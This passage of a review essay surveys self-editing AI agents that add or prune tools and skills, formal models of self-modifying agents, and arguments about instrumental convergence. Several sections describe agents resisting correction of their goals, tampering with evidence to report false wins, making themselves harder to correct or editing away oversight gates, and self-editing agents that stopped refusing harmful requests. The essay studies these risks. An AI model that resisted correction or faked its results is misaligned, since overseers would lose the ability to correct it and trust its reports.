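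The tests worked better than a general limit on change because they specified particular behaviors to keep. In one of Yi and colleagues' examples, an edit improved how a skill ranked search results but dropped an earlier step that removed duplicates. The answers still looked right when there were no duplicates. A test that checked the steps as well as the answer caught the mistake, and the agent restored the missing step while keeping the better ranking. Across the experiments, such repairs mainly helped the agent learn new tasks. When the researchers used the tests only to reject edits rather than repair them, losses on old tasks hardly changed, but accuracy on new tasks dropped to 57.7%.

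A test can protect only what its author thought to check. Old tasks that resembled one of the tests got worse after 4% of accepted edits, compared with 18% for tasks that did not. The tests also missed more damage when an edit involved five skills at once, and they were less reliable for actions the agent could not undo. They can also preserve an old mistake if it is recorded as a success in the agent's records.

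Whether tests are written before or after an edit is proposed also matters. When a language model wrote new tests after seeing a proposed edit, 24% of the repaired skills that passed still made the agent worse at old tasks. With tests set in advance, the figure was 9%.

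## Self-editing agents that cut or add tools and skills

Self-editing agents can lose abilities by accident, but an agent might also remove a tool or skill because the agent works better without it. In the best-known experiments, the agents started with simple scaffolds and improved mainly by adding to them.

### Agents that grew

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It started with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

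1. A fixed rule picks an earlier version of the agent, favoring versions with high test scores and few descendants.
2. That version studies the records of its own test runs and proposes a feature to add.
3. It writes the feature into its code, which creates a new version.
4. The system tests the new version and keeps it if it can still edit code.

The agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agent's language model stayed the same, so the gains came from the scaffold. The new features included better editing tools, better handling of long inputs, and a form of peer review.

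Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, class these updates as joint work, because a diagnosis guides each edit and a test decides whether to keep the result. The procedure also favors growth, because it calls for a new feature in every version and being smaller or cheaper doesn't help a version get selected as the one to build on.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, did include cost and time in the score. Their agent, SICA, builds on whichever of its versions has the highest value of:

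U = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Cost and time are averages per problem, and running out of time halves the score. A gain of one percentage point in accuracy offsets 20 cents of added cost or six seconds of added time. A tool that raised accuracy by one point but added ten seconds would lower U.

At first, SICA could change a file only by overwriting all of it. It soon wrote tools that edit part of a file, and its ninth version added a tool that finds where a piece of code is defined. The table gives results for some of its versions. The SWE-bench column covers only 50 problems, so small differences could be due to chance.

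| Version | SWE-bench (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Cost per problem | Time per problem (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17 | 65 | $1.91 | 130 |
| 4 | 38 | 54 | $2.70 | 148 |
| 9 | 47 | 61 | $2.03 | 126 |
| 14 | 53 | 67 | $2.20 | 117 |
| 15 | 51 | 71 | $1.70 | 115 |

U is about 0.59 for the starting agent, 0.57 for version 4 and 0.68 for version 15, if SICA's four tests are weighted equally and timeouts are ignored. Version 4 more than doubled the SWE-bench score but ranks below the starting agent because it was slower and more expensive. Version 15 had more tools than the starting agent and cost less to run.

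Adding to the scaffold helped much less with mathematics and science questions. In a separate run on two such tests, SICA's average score started at 76% and improved little. One of the models it used, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on those tests without the scaffold. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that parts of the scaffold meant to encourage reasoning interrupted the model's own reasoning. If so, SICA could have improved by deleting those parts.

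Later agents of this kind score much higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that reached 78.3% on a 60-problem sample of SWE-bench and 93.3% on Polyglot. The successor uses a newer language model, so its scaffold may explain only part of the increase.

### Skill files that keep getting longer

In *SkillZip*, Bai, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how skill files grow as agents add lessons from experience. After five rounds of updates, the files were 5.6 times their original length for web search, 3.1 times for mathematics and 6.7 times for spreadsheets. Bai and colleagues say that new content levels off while the text keeps growing, because agents restate the same rule in several branches, examples and warnings.

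The main evidence is a compression test. A language model lists everything a skill file requires, such as when to use the skill, the order of the steps and any exceptions. A program then looks for the shortest text that still covers the whole list. If the model can't interpret a passage, the program leaves it unchanged. Compression shortened the files by 31.2% on average, and the agents' average score went from 0.570 to 0.577.

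Nearly a third of the text was therefore unnecessary for these tests. But removing that much from a file that had grown to five times its original length would still leave it about three and a half times as long as the original, so the result does not show that most of the growth was repetition. Much of the added text was useful, since the longer files did better than the original human-written ones in eight of nine comparisons.

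Bai and colleagues also compressed files after every update in a 16-round run on mathematics, with each agent's own model making the list. The files ended at 1.6 to 1.9 times their original length, compared with 2.5 to 3.7 times without compression, and accuracy was the same or slightly higher. The researchers' procedure still determined what could be removed, and the researchers did not test unrelated tasks.

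### Removing parts of a scaffold

Like Omohundro, the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts better efficiency, problem-solving and reliability as improvements. Removing part of a scaffold is less risky than pruning a network's weights. Ren, Chen and colleagues note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) that changes to a scaffold are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model.

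In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned four existing scaffolds. They divided each one by hand into parts, such as tools, instructions and ways of managing memory, then switched off one part at a time on a set of practice tasks and recorded the agent's score and token use. In the main version of the method, a fixed rule keeps any part whose removal clearly lowers the score and removes the others in order, starting with those that do least to save tokens.

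In one task, an agent had to find five items of clothing at the lowest total price. Its scaffold included an instruction to look for cheaper alternatives. After it had found the right items, it made 26 more searches and 26 more lookups of product details without changing its choices, until it reached its limit. Without the instruction, it bought the same items at the same price, with 14 calls to the language model instead of 43 and 74% fewer tokens. Removing the instruction did no harm in this task, but it might when the first items the agent finds are not the cheapest.

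Unused parts can also waste tokens because the model has to read their descriptions. In another task, an agent counted an author's books in a library inventory, and its scaffold described 64 skills it did not need. Removing these and two other unused parts cut total tokens by 32%, and the agent still gave the correct answer in the same number of steps.

Removing the wrong tool can make an agent less efficient. One scaffold for answering questions about scientific papers had a tool that submitted the answer and ended the task. Without it, the agent could still write an answer but couldn't finish normally. In one case it kept searching and answering until it ran out of steps. Removing the tool that selected relevant passages also increased token use, because the agent summarized every passage it had collected.

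Gao and colleagues also pruned OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, and tested it on varied questions. With 24 of its 27 parts removed, it succeeded in 35.0% of attempts (63 of 180), compared with 29.4% (53 of 180) for the full scaffold. The gain could be chance, especially since this was the best result among the several sizes they tested. Removing the last three parts lowered the success rate to 14.4%, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

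Results from single trials are even less certain. In one trial on customer-service tasks for a retailer, the score rose from 67.5% with the full scaffold to 85.0% with all 48 removable parts gone, but the average increase over three trials was slight. The scaffold for scientific papers did best with nothing removed.

Gao and colleagues tested the pruned scaffolds on new tasks, but only of the same kinds as before. OpenHands' 27 parts included separate guidance on code quality, version control, pull requests and setting up software. Pruning left three parts, so at least one of these four must have been removed. The loss may not matter for answering questions, but it could matter for programming, which they did not test.

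### Testing a skill by deleting its parts

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProx*, use a similar test on the text of a skill. Their system first lets an agent improve a skill for editing spreadsheets, then divides the text into parts and measures what each part contributes:

contribution of a part = accuracy with the whole skill − accuracy without that part

A negative result means the agent did better without the part. For example, if an agent gets 46% of cells right with the whole skill and 49% without one section, the result for that section is −3 percentage points.

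The system uses a fixed rule to choose which part of the skill to cut, considering only parts with a negative contribution and starting with the worst. A language model then rewrites the skill to remove the part, shorten it or merge it with another. The system accepts the rewrite, also by a fixed rule, if the skill is shorter, the agent completes at least as many test tasks perfectly as before, and its accuracy on individual cells falls by no more than two points. It stops accepting cuts once the skill is at least 10% shorter.

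With one model, pruning raised accuracy on new spreadsheet tasks from 52.0% to 54.5%. Zheng and colleagues also pruned three finished skills by different amounts. Accuracy averaged 50.3% without pruning, 52.3% with about a quarter of the text removed, and 51.0% with three-quarters removed. It began to decline only after they had removed about 80%.

This cut is much deeper than the 31% in Bai and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that their method must keep every requirement it finds, including rare exceptions, while testing by deletion protects only what the test tasks use. An exception that matters once in 1,000 spreadsheets will probably seem useless in a short test.

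Testing one part at a time can also be misleading when two parts do the same job. Suppose a warning not to overwrite the original file appears in two sections of a skill. Deleting either warning alone has no effect, so both seem unnecessary, but deleting both could lead the agent to overwrite the file. SkillProx reduces this risk by testing the skill again after every cut.

Zheng and colleagues tested the finished skills on other, fairly similar tasks. On two sets of questions about tables, their largest recent model scored 86.2% and 80.0% with the finished skills, and 85.7% and 78.0% with the original human-written skill. They did not compare pruned and unpruned skills on these questions, so the effect of the cuts alone is unknown.

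### Deleting skills that go unused

A simpler rule is to delete whatever the agent has stopped using. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*. Their agents make 50 or 100 attempts at the same problem, which is either training a machine-learning model or speeding up a piece of code. After each attempt, the agent can write down lessons as skills, and before the next one it picks which skills to use. The rule deletes any skill the agent has not picked for five attempts in a row.

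The rule improved results by a relative 4.1% on average compared with keeping every skill, with gains of 1.0% to 6.8% across all six combinations of model and benchmark. For one model, it left 31 skills at the end of a run instead of 312. Merging similar skills improved results by 2.2%, and turning the most useful ones into permanent instructions improved them by 3.0%.

The agent's choices determine which skills survive, but it never decides to delete one. Each problem starts with an empty collection of skills, so Tam and colleagues could not measure whether a deleted skill would have helped with a different problem. An agent with more varied work could easily lose skills it still needs. If it needs a skill in a random 10% of its tasks, it has a 59% chance of going five tasks without using that skill. For a skill needed in 2% of tasks, the chance is 90%.

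*HYPERSKILL* (Xu, Yang and Huang, 2026) avoids this problem by deleting an item from memory only after the agent has used it a minimum number of times with poor results, measured by success and the number of steps taken. This rule protects rarely used skills, but it also means the agent keeps skills it never uses.

Tam and colleagues found a larger benefit from keeping old information in a shorter form. They stored a brief summary of every attempt and let the agent reopen the full record, which improved results by 8.6% on average. The agent could see records of 42 past attempts on average, instead of about six, while using about a third fewer context tokens. As in the cost model, archiving saved resources without risking permanent loss.

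### Cuts that a model makes without testing

In the studies above, fixed rules or tests limited what a model could remove. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models without those limits in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. They asked six language models to find problems in expert-written skills and improve them, 30 times in a row. The models saw no tasks or results, so they alone decided what to keep.

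Every model then did worse with its rewritten skills than with the originals. On a varied set of agent tasks, the success rate fell by an average of 7.1 points after one rewrite and 14.6 after thirty. On medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% that the models achieved with no skill.

To find out what the models had removed, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version, then checked which parts of the expert's skill appeared in those ten. After thirty rewrites, the models had kept 84.2% of the parts that appeared in all ten, but only 23.1% of the parts that appeared in none. Restoring the lost parts that the models would not have written themselves recovered most of the lost performance on the agent tasks, about twice as much as restoring the other lost parts.

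Restoring the text raised the score, so these cuts were errors rather than shedding. The models also reversed the cost model's priorities by first cutting the parts they could not easily rebuild. The skills were specific to the test tasks, so the study does not show whether the models became worse at anything else.

### Models that settled on fewer strategies

An agent can also narrow its behavior without deleting anything. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) told copies of a small language model to find and free storage space in a simulated computer network. They trained the next version on the attempts that gained space, and repeated this until each of three lines of models reached its thirteenth version.

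Two of the lines ended up gaining several times as much space per run as their first versions. The third improved at first but lost most of its gains in its last two versions. It had trained on its three most successful earlier batches of data, however old they were. Dodgson and colleagues think those batches contained good strategies that did not work well together.

Maps of the strategies the models proposed suggest that all three lines came to rely on fewer of them. The models dropped or merged far more strategies than they added. A fixed rule removed failed attempts from the training data, and the researchers decided which earlier batches each line would use, so no agent chose to give up these strategies.

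This study did measure a more general ability, programming skill, which declined slightly in all three lines. On a standard programming test, the original model solved 77.6% of problems on the first try, and the final versions solved 74.1% to 75.6%. With four tries, the original solved 85.4% and the final versions 79.9% to 82.3%. Each batch of training data also included some older programming questions and answers, which may have kept the loss small.

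## Mathematical models of agents that rewrite themselves

Experiments show how particular agents changed themselves in particular tests, while mathematical models can be used to derive what any agent would do under given assumptions about what it wants, knows and can change. In the three models below, the agent makes its own changes, so the results apply directly to self-modification. However, the assumptions are much simpler than any real agent's circumstances.

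### Present goals and future goals

Omohundro argued that an agent will usually protect its goals, because a later version with different goals will do less to achieve the current ones. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into a mathematical model and looked for cases where it fails.

In this model, the agent chooses at each step both an action and the policy that will choose its next action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, so an agent can learn from experience without changing its policy. It modifies itself only when it replaces the policy.

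A utility function u gives each step a score from 0 to 1, and the agent gives less weight to later steps. A discount factor γ, which is less than 1, multiplies the score once for every step of delay. The most an agent can achieve in total is therefore 1/(1 − γ). The value of an action is the score for the current step plus the discounted value V of everything after it:

value = E[u + γV]

Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that use this formula in different ways. A *hedonistic* agent scores each outcome by the goal it will have when that outcome occurs. An *ignorant* agent uses its present goal but predicts the future as though it will keep following its present policy, however it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present goal but correctly predicts how its modified self would act.

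Suppose a chess robot plays one game per step, wins 60% of its games and has a discount factor of 0.9. If it stays as it is, its expected total is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. It could instead rewrite its goal so that every outcome counts as a win, or delete its chess program. Suppose either change would make it play carelessly and win only 10% of its games, starting with the next one. Its total by the original goal would then be 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. The table compares each agent's estimate with this true value.

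| | Stay the same | Count every outcome as a win | Delete the chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic agent's estimate | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant agent's estimate | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic agent's estimate | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| True value by the original goal | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal so that it scores 1 at every step. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is the best choice for any hedonistic agent, since no higher score is possible. Its chess skill then no longer matters to it. As they define it, this agent also ignores how a change will affect its later choices, so it sees no harm in deleting the chess program. A version that foresaw those effects would keep the program if deletion were the only change available, but it would still prefer to rewrite its goal.

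The ignorant agent has no preference among the three options. If it picked one at random, it would average 3 by the original goal, half of what it could have had, which is a mistake even by the agent's own goal. An ignorant agent could also damage itself for a tiny immediate gain. If deleting the program raised its chance of winning the current game to 61%, the agent would estimate the value of deletion at 6.01 and delete the program, although the true value would be 1.51.

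Only the realistic agent can safely be given the option to rewrite itself. If its first policy is optimal for its original goal, every later version will also act optimally for that goal. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act worse after some observation it might make. Keeping its present policy would avoid that loss and do at least as well in every other case, so the agent would expect to do better by keeping it. An optimal agent would therefore reject the new policy, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

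### What a realistic agent could still lose

The theorem guarantees the agent's results only in situations that its own actions can lead to, so the agent can still lose abilities that do not affect those results. If the chess robot always opens by moving its king's pawn, it could forget how to continue after any other first move and still win as many games. It has no reason to forget this in Everitt and colleagues' model, where thinking and storage use no resources. It would have a reason if they did, as in the earlier model that accounts for resource use.

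A realistic agent might also choose to become worse at learning. Designers often make an agent try some actions at random so that it doesn't get stuck with a mistaken picture of the world. Suppose the chess robot tries an unusual opening in 10% of its games, and values each of those games at 0.3, counting anything it might learn. It then expects an average of 0.57 per game and a total of 5.7, which it can raise to 6 by removing the random openings. But if one of those openings would win 80% of the time, the robot may never find out. In that case, the change is an error when judged by actual results, even though it counts as shedding by the robot's own estimates.

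Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that learn what to value. If the designers plan to teach the robot to care about checkers by altering its utility function, a realistic agent will judge its altered self by how much chess it wins, so it would rather turn itself into an agent that no longer learns what to value. For the same reason, it would resist designers who wanted to correct a goal they had specified badly.

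The theorem also does not rule out an agent tampering with its evidence. The chess robot could alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened, without changing its utility function.

### How small errors of choice can grow

The safety result assumes that the agent always chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents that fall slightly short in one of four ways: they make imperfect choices, have a goal that differs from what people want, have a wrong model of the world, or discount the future too heavily. Only imperfect choices can make an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially.

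Suppose the first version of an agent makes a choice whose expected total is within ε of the best possible. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the first step, so the agent can accept a very large loss if it is far enough away. The most it can lose by step t, measured from that step onward, is:

largest loss = min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is there because an agent cannot lose more than everything.

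Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit by passing control along a chain of versions. At each step, one action scores 1 and the other scores 0. Each version chooses an action and its successor. The early versions all choose the action that scores 1, but from some point on, every version chooses the action that scores 0.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the useless versions can begin at step 45. Discounted to the first step, everything from step 45 onward is worth 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097 out of a possible 10, so losing it is within the agent's tolerance of 0.1. The table shows the same loss measured from later steps.

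| Step | Future value lost, out of 10 | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.29 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.56 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The loss grows by about 11% per step until nothing is left. With γ = 0.99 and the same tolerated loss of 1% of the possible total, the same kind of chain would reach that point at step 460.

The chain works because only the first version has to meet the standard. If every version's choice had to be within 0.1 of the best possible at its own step, the second version would fail, because the loss grows to about 0.108 by then. An agent that applied the same standard to each new version could never be more than 0.1 short of the best possible.

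*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats an agent built on a language model as a fixed model plus code that can change. It separates the tasks users set from the task of writing the next modification. Each update changes the agent that will write later ones, so an update could leave the agent just as good at its users' tasks but worse at improving itself. A test on users' tasks would miss this.

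Whether the chain's collapse matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. An agent that cares little about the distant future has lost almost nothing by its own standards. But designers often use discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. These designers would care about step 45 as much as step 1, so for them the collapse is a serious failure.

An agent can also accept a large loss because it is unlikely. Tětek and colleagues give an example in which the agent's first observation determines how much it loses. In a version of this example with the same numbers as before, suppose there is a 1% chance of an event after which the agent needs a particular skill at every step. If the event happened, an agent without the skill would lose 9 of the possible 10. The expected loss is 0.09, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 could delete the skill.

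### Errors of knowledge

Mistaken goals or beliefs do not cause this kind of decline if the agent always chooses perfectly according to them. Each version shares the same goals and beliefs and rejects any change that looks harmful by them. The agent may do the wrong thing, but it will not drift further with each change. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limits on the loss at every step are as follows.

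| Error | Largest loss | Example, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each step's score is wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.20 |
| Each prediction is wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |

The loss from discounting too heavily also has a fixed limit, but it can be very large. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9. The agent would then rather win only its next seven games than lose those seven and win every game after them, because it values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8. With the right discount factor, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2. Such an agent would give up a skill that helps only after the seventh game if doing so helped it win the first seven. Learned optimizers that researchers tuned on short training runs failed in much the same way.

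Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases and do not claim that most agents would behave this way. They assume that the agent can change anything about itself at any time, and that nobody steps in to correct it. Their measure of error only sets a maximum. An agent whose errors were usually tiny and occasionally large, or one that knew it was unreliable and hesitated to change itself, might do better or worse than the formulas suggest.

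### When an agent's models outgrow its data

Everitt's and Tětek's teams ask whether an agent will keep acting well. A third model concerns whether it will still be able to learn. An agent that learns from examples chooses from a set of hypotheses, and it can change that set by modifying itself. A larger set is more likely to contain a good hypothesis, but also makes it easier to choose a bad one that happens to fit the examples.

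The *VC dimension* measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of examples for which the set contains a model matching every possible way of labeling them "yes" or "no". Take models that answer "yes" when a polynomial in one variable x is positive:

- A polynomial of degree 0 is a constant, so the model gives every example the same answer. It can match either label for one example, but it cannot give two examples different labels. The VC dimension is 1.
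- A polynomial of degree 1 can change sign once. It can match any labels for two examples, but not "yes, no, yes" for three in a row. The VC dimension is 2.
- A polynomial of degree k can change sign up to k times, so the VC dimension is k + 1.

Polynomials of degree 9 can fit ten different examples with any labels, even random ones. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model will be right about the next example.

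In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that can make such changes to itself. Its decision rule follows the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for an agent that rewrites its code only when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. Here, the agent must prove that a change will immediately increase its utility. The examples come independently from one fixed source.

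They ask when the agent keeps a standard guarantee from learning theory. The guarantee is that, with enough examples from any source, the agent will very probably find a model almost as good as the best one available. They prove that, under their assumptions, the agent keeps this guarantee after modifying itself if and only if the set of models it can reach has a bounded VC dimension.

The bound on VC dimension has to apply to all the models the agent can reach, taken together. If each change gives the agent a new set containing exactly one model, every set has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can move to any such set can still choose any model. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring all the sets to lie within one larger family whose VC dimension is bounded.

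The reason for the bound comes from a standard result. If K is the VC dimension of the family, m is the number of training examples and d is the accepted chance of failure, then:

error ≤ lowest error in the family + roughly √((K + log(1/d)) / m)

"Roughly" here means up to a constant and some logarithmic factors. Enough examples will make the second term as small as the agent wants as long as K has a limit, but if K can grow forever, no number of examples is always enough.

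Some changes, such as a new network architecture, affect the learning guarantee only by changing which models the agent can represent. If the set of those models has unbounded VC dimension, replacing the training algorithm cannot restore the guarantee.

Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent may choose to grow past the point where the guarantee holds. They assume that the agent can always find a more flexible set of models that fits its data, and that its utility directly rewards greater flexibility. The result depends heavily on the second assumption, which makes growth part of the goal. An agent that was rewarded only for correct future predictions, and that could foresee the effect of a change as Everitt's realistic agent can, would have a reason to refuse a change that left it fitting noise.

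An agent can lose the guarantee and still perform well. The guarantee covers every possible source of examples, including very difficult ones, and large neural networks often learn well without it. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that the risk builds up as an agent expands itself through hundreds of changes.

### A validation margin and a capacity cap

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a change only if it passes two tests, which they call gates. Write V for a model's error rate on validation examples, which the agent does not train on. The gates are:

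- **Validation margin:** V(new) ≤ V(old) − (2e + τ)
- **Capacity cap:** the new model must belong to a family with a VC dimension of at most K

Here e is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error for any model in the family, and τ is the minimum improvement the agent requires. In the worst case, the true error is V(new) + e for the new model and V(old) − e for the old one. Even then, a change that passes the first gate lowers the true error by at least τ.

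For example, suppose e is 3 percentage points and τ is 2. A change must then lower the validation error by at least 8 points. If the agent starts with a true error of 40% and the best model in the family has one of 30%, the true error can fall by only 10 points, which allows at most five changes. The gate would also reject a real improvement of 5 points if the validation error fell by only 5 points. More validation examples would make e smaller and let the agent accept such changes.

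The margin works only with the cap, because an agent that tries enough models on the same validation examples will eventually find one that does well on them by luck. The cap limits how much luck can help, so the agent can safely reuse the examples for many changes, provided it chooses the family and the thresholds before seeing the examples. Yi and colleagues' tests for edited skills had a similar advantage when a language model wrote them before seeing the edit.

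Wang and colleagues tried the gates on simulated data with 150 training examples, 60 validation examples and polynomials of degree up to 30. A learner that accepted every increase in degree that did not worsen its fit to the training examples ended with a test error of 40.9%, compared with 35.0% with the gates. The researchers had flipped 35% of the labels at random, so even a perfect rule would have had an error of about 35%.

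The cap in this test was 31. For polynomials in one variable, that would allow every degree up to 30, so the validation margin may explain most or all of the result. The experiment is good evidence that checking changes against new examples helps, but weaker evidence that the cap does.

### What the capacity result implies about shrinking

A learner has a reason to limit its growth when data are scarce. Suppose a small family of models has a VC dimension of 5 and a lowest possible error of 20%. A larger family has a VC dimension of 50 and a lowest possible error of 5%. The table adds √(K/m) to the lowest error and ignores the other factors in the formula.

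| Training examples | Small family (%) | Large family (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 12 |

The small family has a much better guarantee with 100 examples, but the large one does with 10,000, and keeping to the small one would then prevent a useful improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest a cap on VC dimension that rises with the square root of the number of examples, so 100 times as much data would raise the cap tenfold.

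None of this shows that a rational agent will reduce its own capacity. An agent with a large family of models and little data can limit its search to the simple ones and keep the rest for when it has more data. The capacity result is no reason to delete the larger models unless keeping them uses resources the agent needs elsewhere.

An agent that shrinks its own memory can even lose the ability to learn. Wang and colleagues consider an agent that has to learn a cutoff, such as "answer yes to every whole number above 1,000". These rules have a VC dimension of only 1, and an ordinary computer can learn any of them. But if the agent reduces its memory to a fixed number of states, it can end up with at most as many different rules as it has states. There are infinitely many possible cutoffs, so for some of them it will keep making mistakes however many examples it sees. The VC dimension of the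 rules it is trying to learn is still 1, so capping that number would not prevent the loss.

### Changes that make an agent harder to correct

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that an agent could also have an incentive to make itself less responsive to feedback if corrections tend to lower its expected utility. It might remove concepts that do not help its score but that people would need in order to correct it. It might also keep learning from its task reward while giving less and less weight to human corrections. In either case it could perform its usual tasks as well as before, so the loss would be in plasticity. The change would count as shedding if it raised the agent's score.

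The experiment offers little evidence that this happens. It compared two versions of a small classifier trained on simulated data, one that stopped training at a set limit and one that trained for longer. Both were about 92% accurate. After each received the same small set of corrections, the version that had stopped early improved by 0.50 points on similar cases, and the other by 0.44. The results varied so much between runs that the difference could easily be chance. People, not the classifier itself, decided how long each version trained.

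The argument is stronger in theory, because it resembles Everitt and colleagues' conclusion that a realistic agent would rather stop learning than let its goal change. Wang and colleagues propose another gate, which would reject any change that makes the agent too hard to correct. They also propose that the agent be required to reserve some capacity for corrections. They add that such a gate is useless if the agent can edit it. A realistic agent might keep a capacity cap that it expects to improve its predictions, but it would have no such reason to keep a gate meant to let people change its goal.

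## What shrinking implies for instrumental convergence

The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model keeps or drops an ability according to what its goal requires. The instrumental convergence thesis covers a harder case, in which an observer doesn't know the goal but still wants to predict the agent's behavior. The argument for the thesis, and for the danger that people see in it, has four steps:

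1. Greater ability would help an agent achieve almost any goal.
2. So most agents have a reason to gain it.
3. So most agents will try to gain it.
4. So they will pursue it far enough to endanger people.

Bostrom goes from the first step to the third within his definition of the thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that something would be useful to agents from the claims that they will pursue it and that they will do so to a catastrophic degree. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also thinks the inference is bad. A billion dollars would help Gallow do many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to get it because trying would take too much time and might fail.

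Shedding abilities is a problem for the second step. Ability is useful to almost any agent if it uses no resources, but in the cost model an agent can do better without an ability that takes a lot of resources to run. Such an agent has no reason to gain the ability and may have a reason to remove it.

Erosion and error are problems for the third step. An agent can have good reason to keep an ability and lose it anyway, as happened with the models that kept rewriting expert skill files and did worse with the rewritten versions. These failures make a claim about what agents have reason to do a less reliable guide to what they will do, though they don't refute it. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to recognize their instrumental reasons more often, which should make errors of this kind rarer.

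The fourth step is about how much an agent wants and how far it will go to get it. Thorstad notes that most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it and hardly any want to rule the world. Losing abilities doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. Some self-editing coding agents stopped refusing harmful requests but could still write code.

### Agents with randomly chosen goals

Gallow's simplest counterexample is an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no need to enhance its own cognition, develop technology or hoard resources, and doing any of these would delay the milk. The example shows that some goals give an agent no reason to improve itself, but not that such goals are common. The agent also has no reason to make itself less capable, unless deleting an ability would somehow get the milk there sooner.

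To find out what most goals favor, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. The draw gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The numbers are drawn independently and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected value according to the numbers drawn.

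Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two single actions. With three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, provided the numbers come from the same bell curve. The possible expected values of an action then have a spread proportional to:

√(Σ P(W)²)

Suppose each outcome's utility is drawn independently from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of an action's expected utility is then the square root of the sum of P(W)² over all outcomes, where P(W) is the probability that the action leads to outcome W. This is 1 for an action with one certain outcome and 0.5 for an action with four equally likely outcomes. An action whose expected utility has a wider spread is more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst.

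Gallow finds no general bias toward cognitive enhancement. If anything, enhancement seems to leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter. By the same reasoning, giving up an ability could leave less to chance and so be slightly favored.

There is also a bias toward actions that allow more choices later. Suppose a robot sees ten prizes, one per day, and must take exactly one. If its values for them are random, there is a 90% chance that it prefers one of the last nine, so it will probably wait on the first day. The same bias makes an agent likely to keep abilities that give it later choices. But the bias can also work against survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The bias favors playing because playing can lead to more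 choices.

Gallow also finds a bias toward preserving desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between prizes a and b, but would certainly choose a if it changed its desires now. Changing its desires leads to one outcome, getting a with changed desires, while keeping them lets it choose the better of two, getting a or b with its desires unchanged. If the values of all three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two-thirds of the time.

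These biases make some choices more likely than others without making any of them likely. Gallow compares this to asking someone for a number between one and a billion. They are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

### Counting whole plans

Gallow posted an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, online in 2023, and a reader objected that it compared the wrong things. The reader imagined an agent with a million steps to change a world described by 1,000 numbers. It can make a million small edits, or spend the first step improving its technology and then make 999,999 edits ten times as large. The thesis is about how many of the best plans begin with the improvement, and that could be nearly all of them, even though any particular sequence of small edits may be as likely to suit a random goal as any particular sequence of large ones. *Instrumental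 convergence* similarly describes the idea as many different goals leading to similar strategies.

Gallow replied that two biases would work in opposite directions in such a case. More plans may begin with the improvement, but those plans may also be less predictable, and Gallow didn't know which effect would be larger. The reader answered that neither bias would apply if every action had a known result and the improvement left the number of available actions unchanged.

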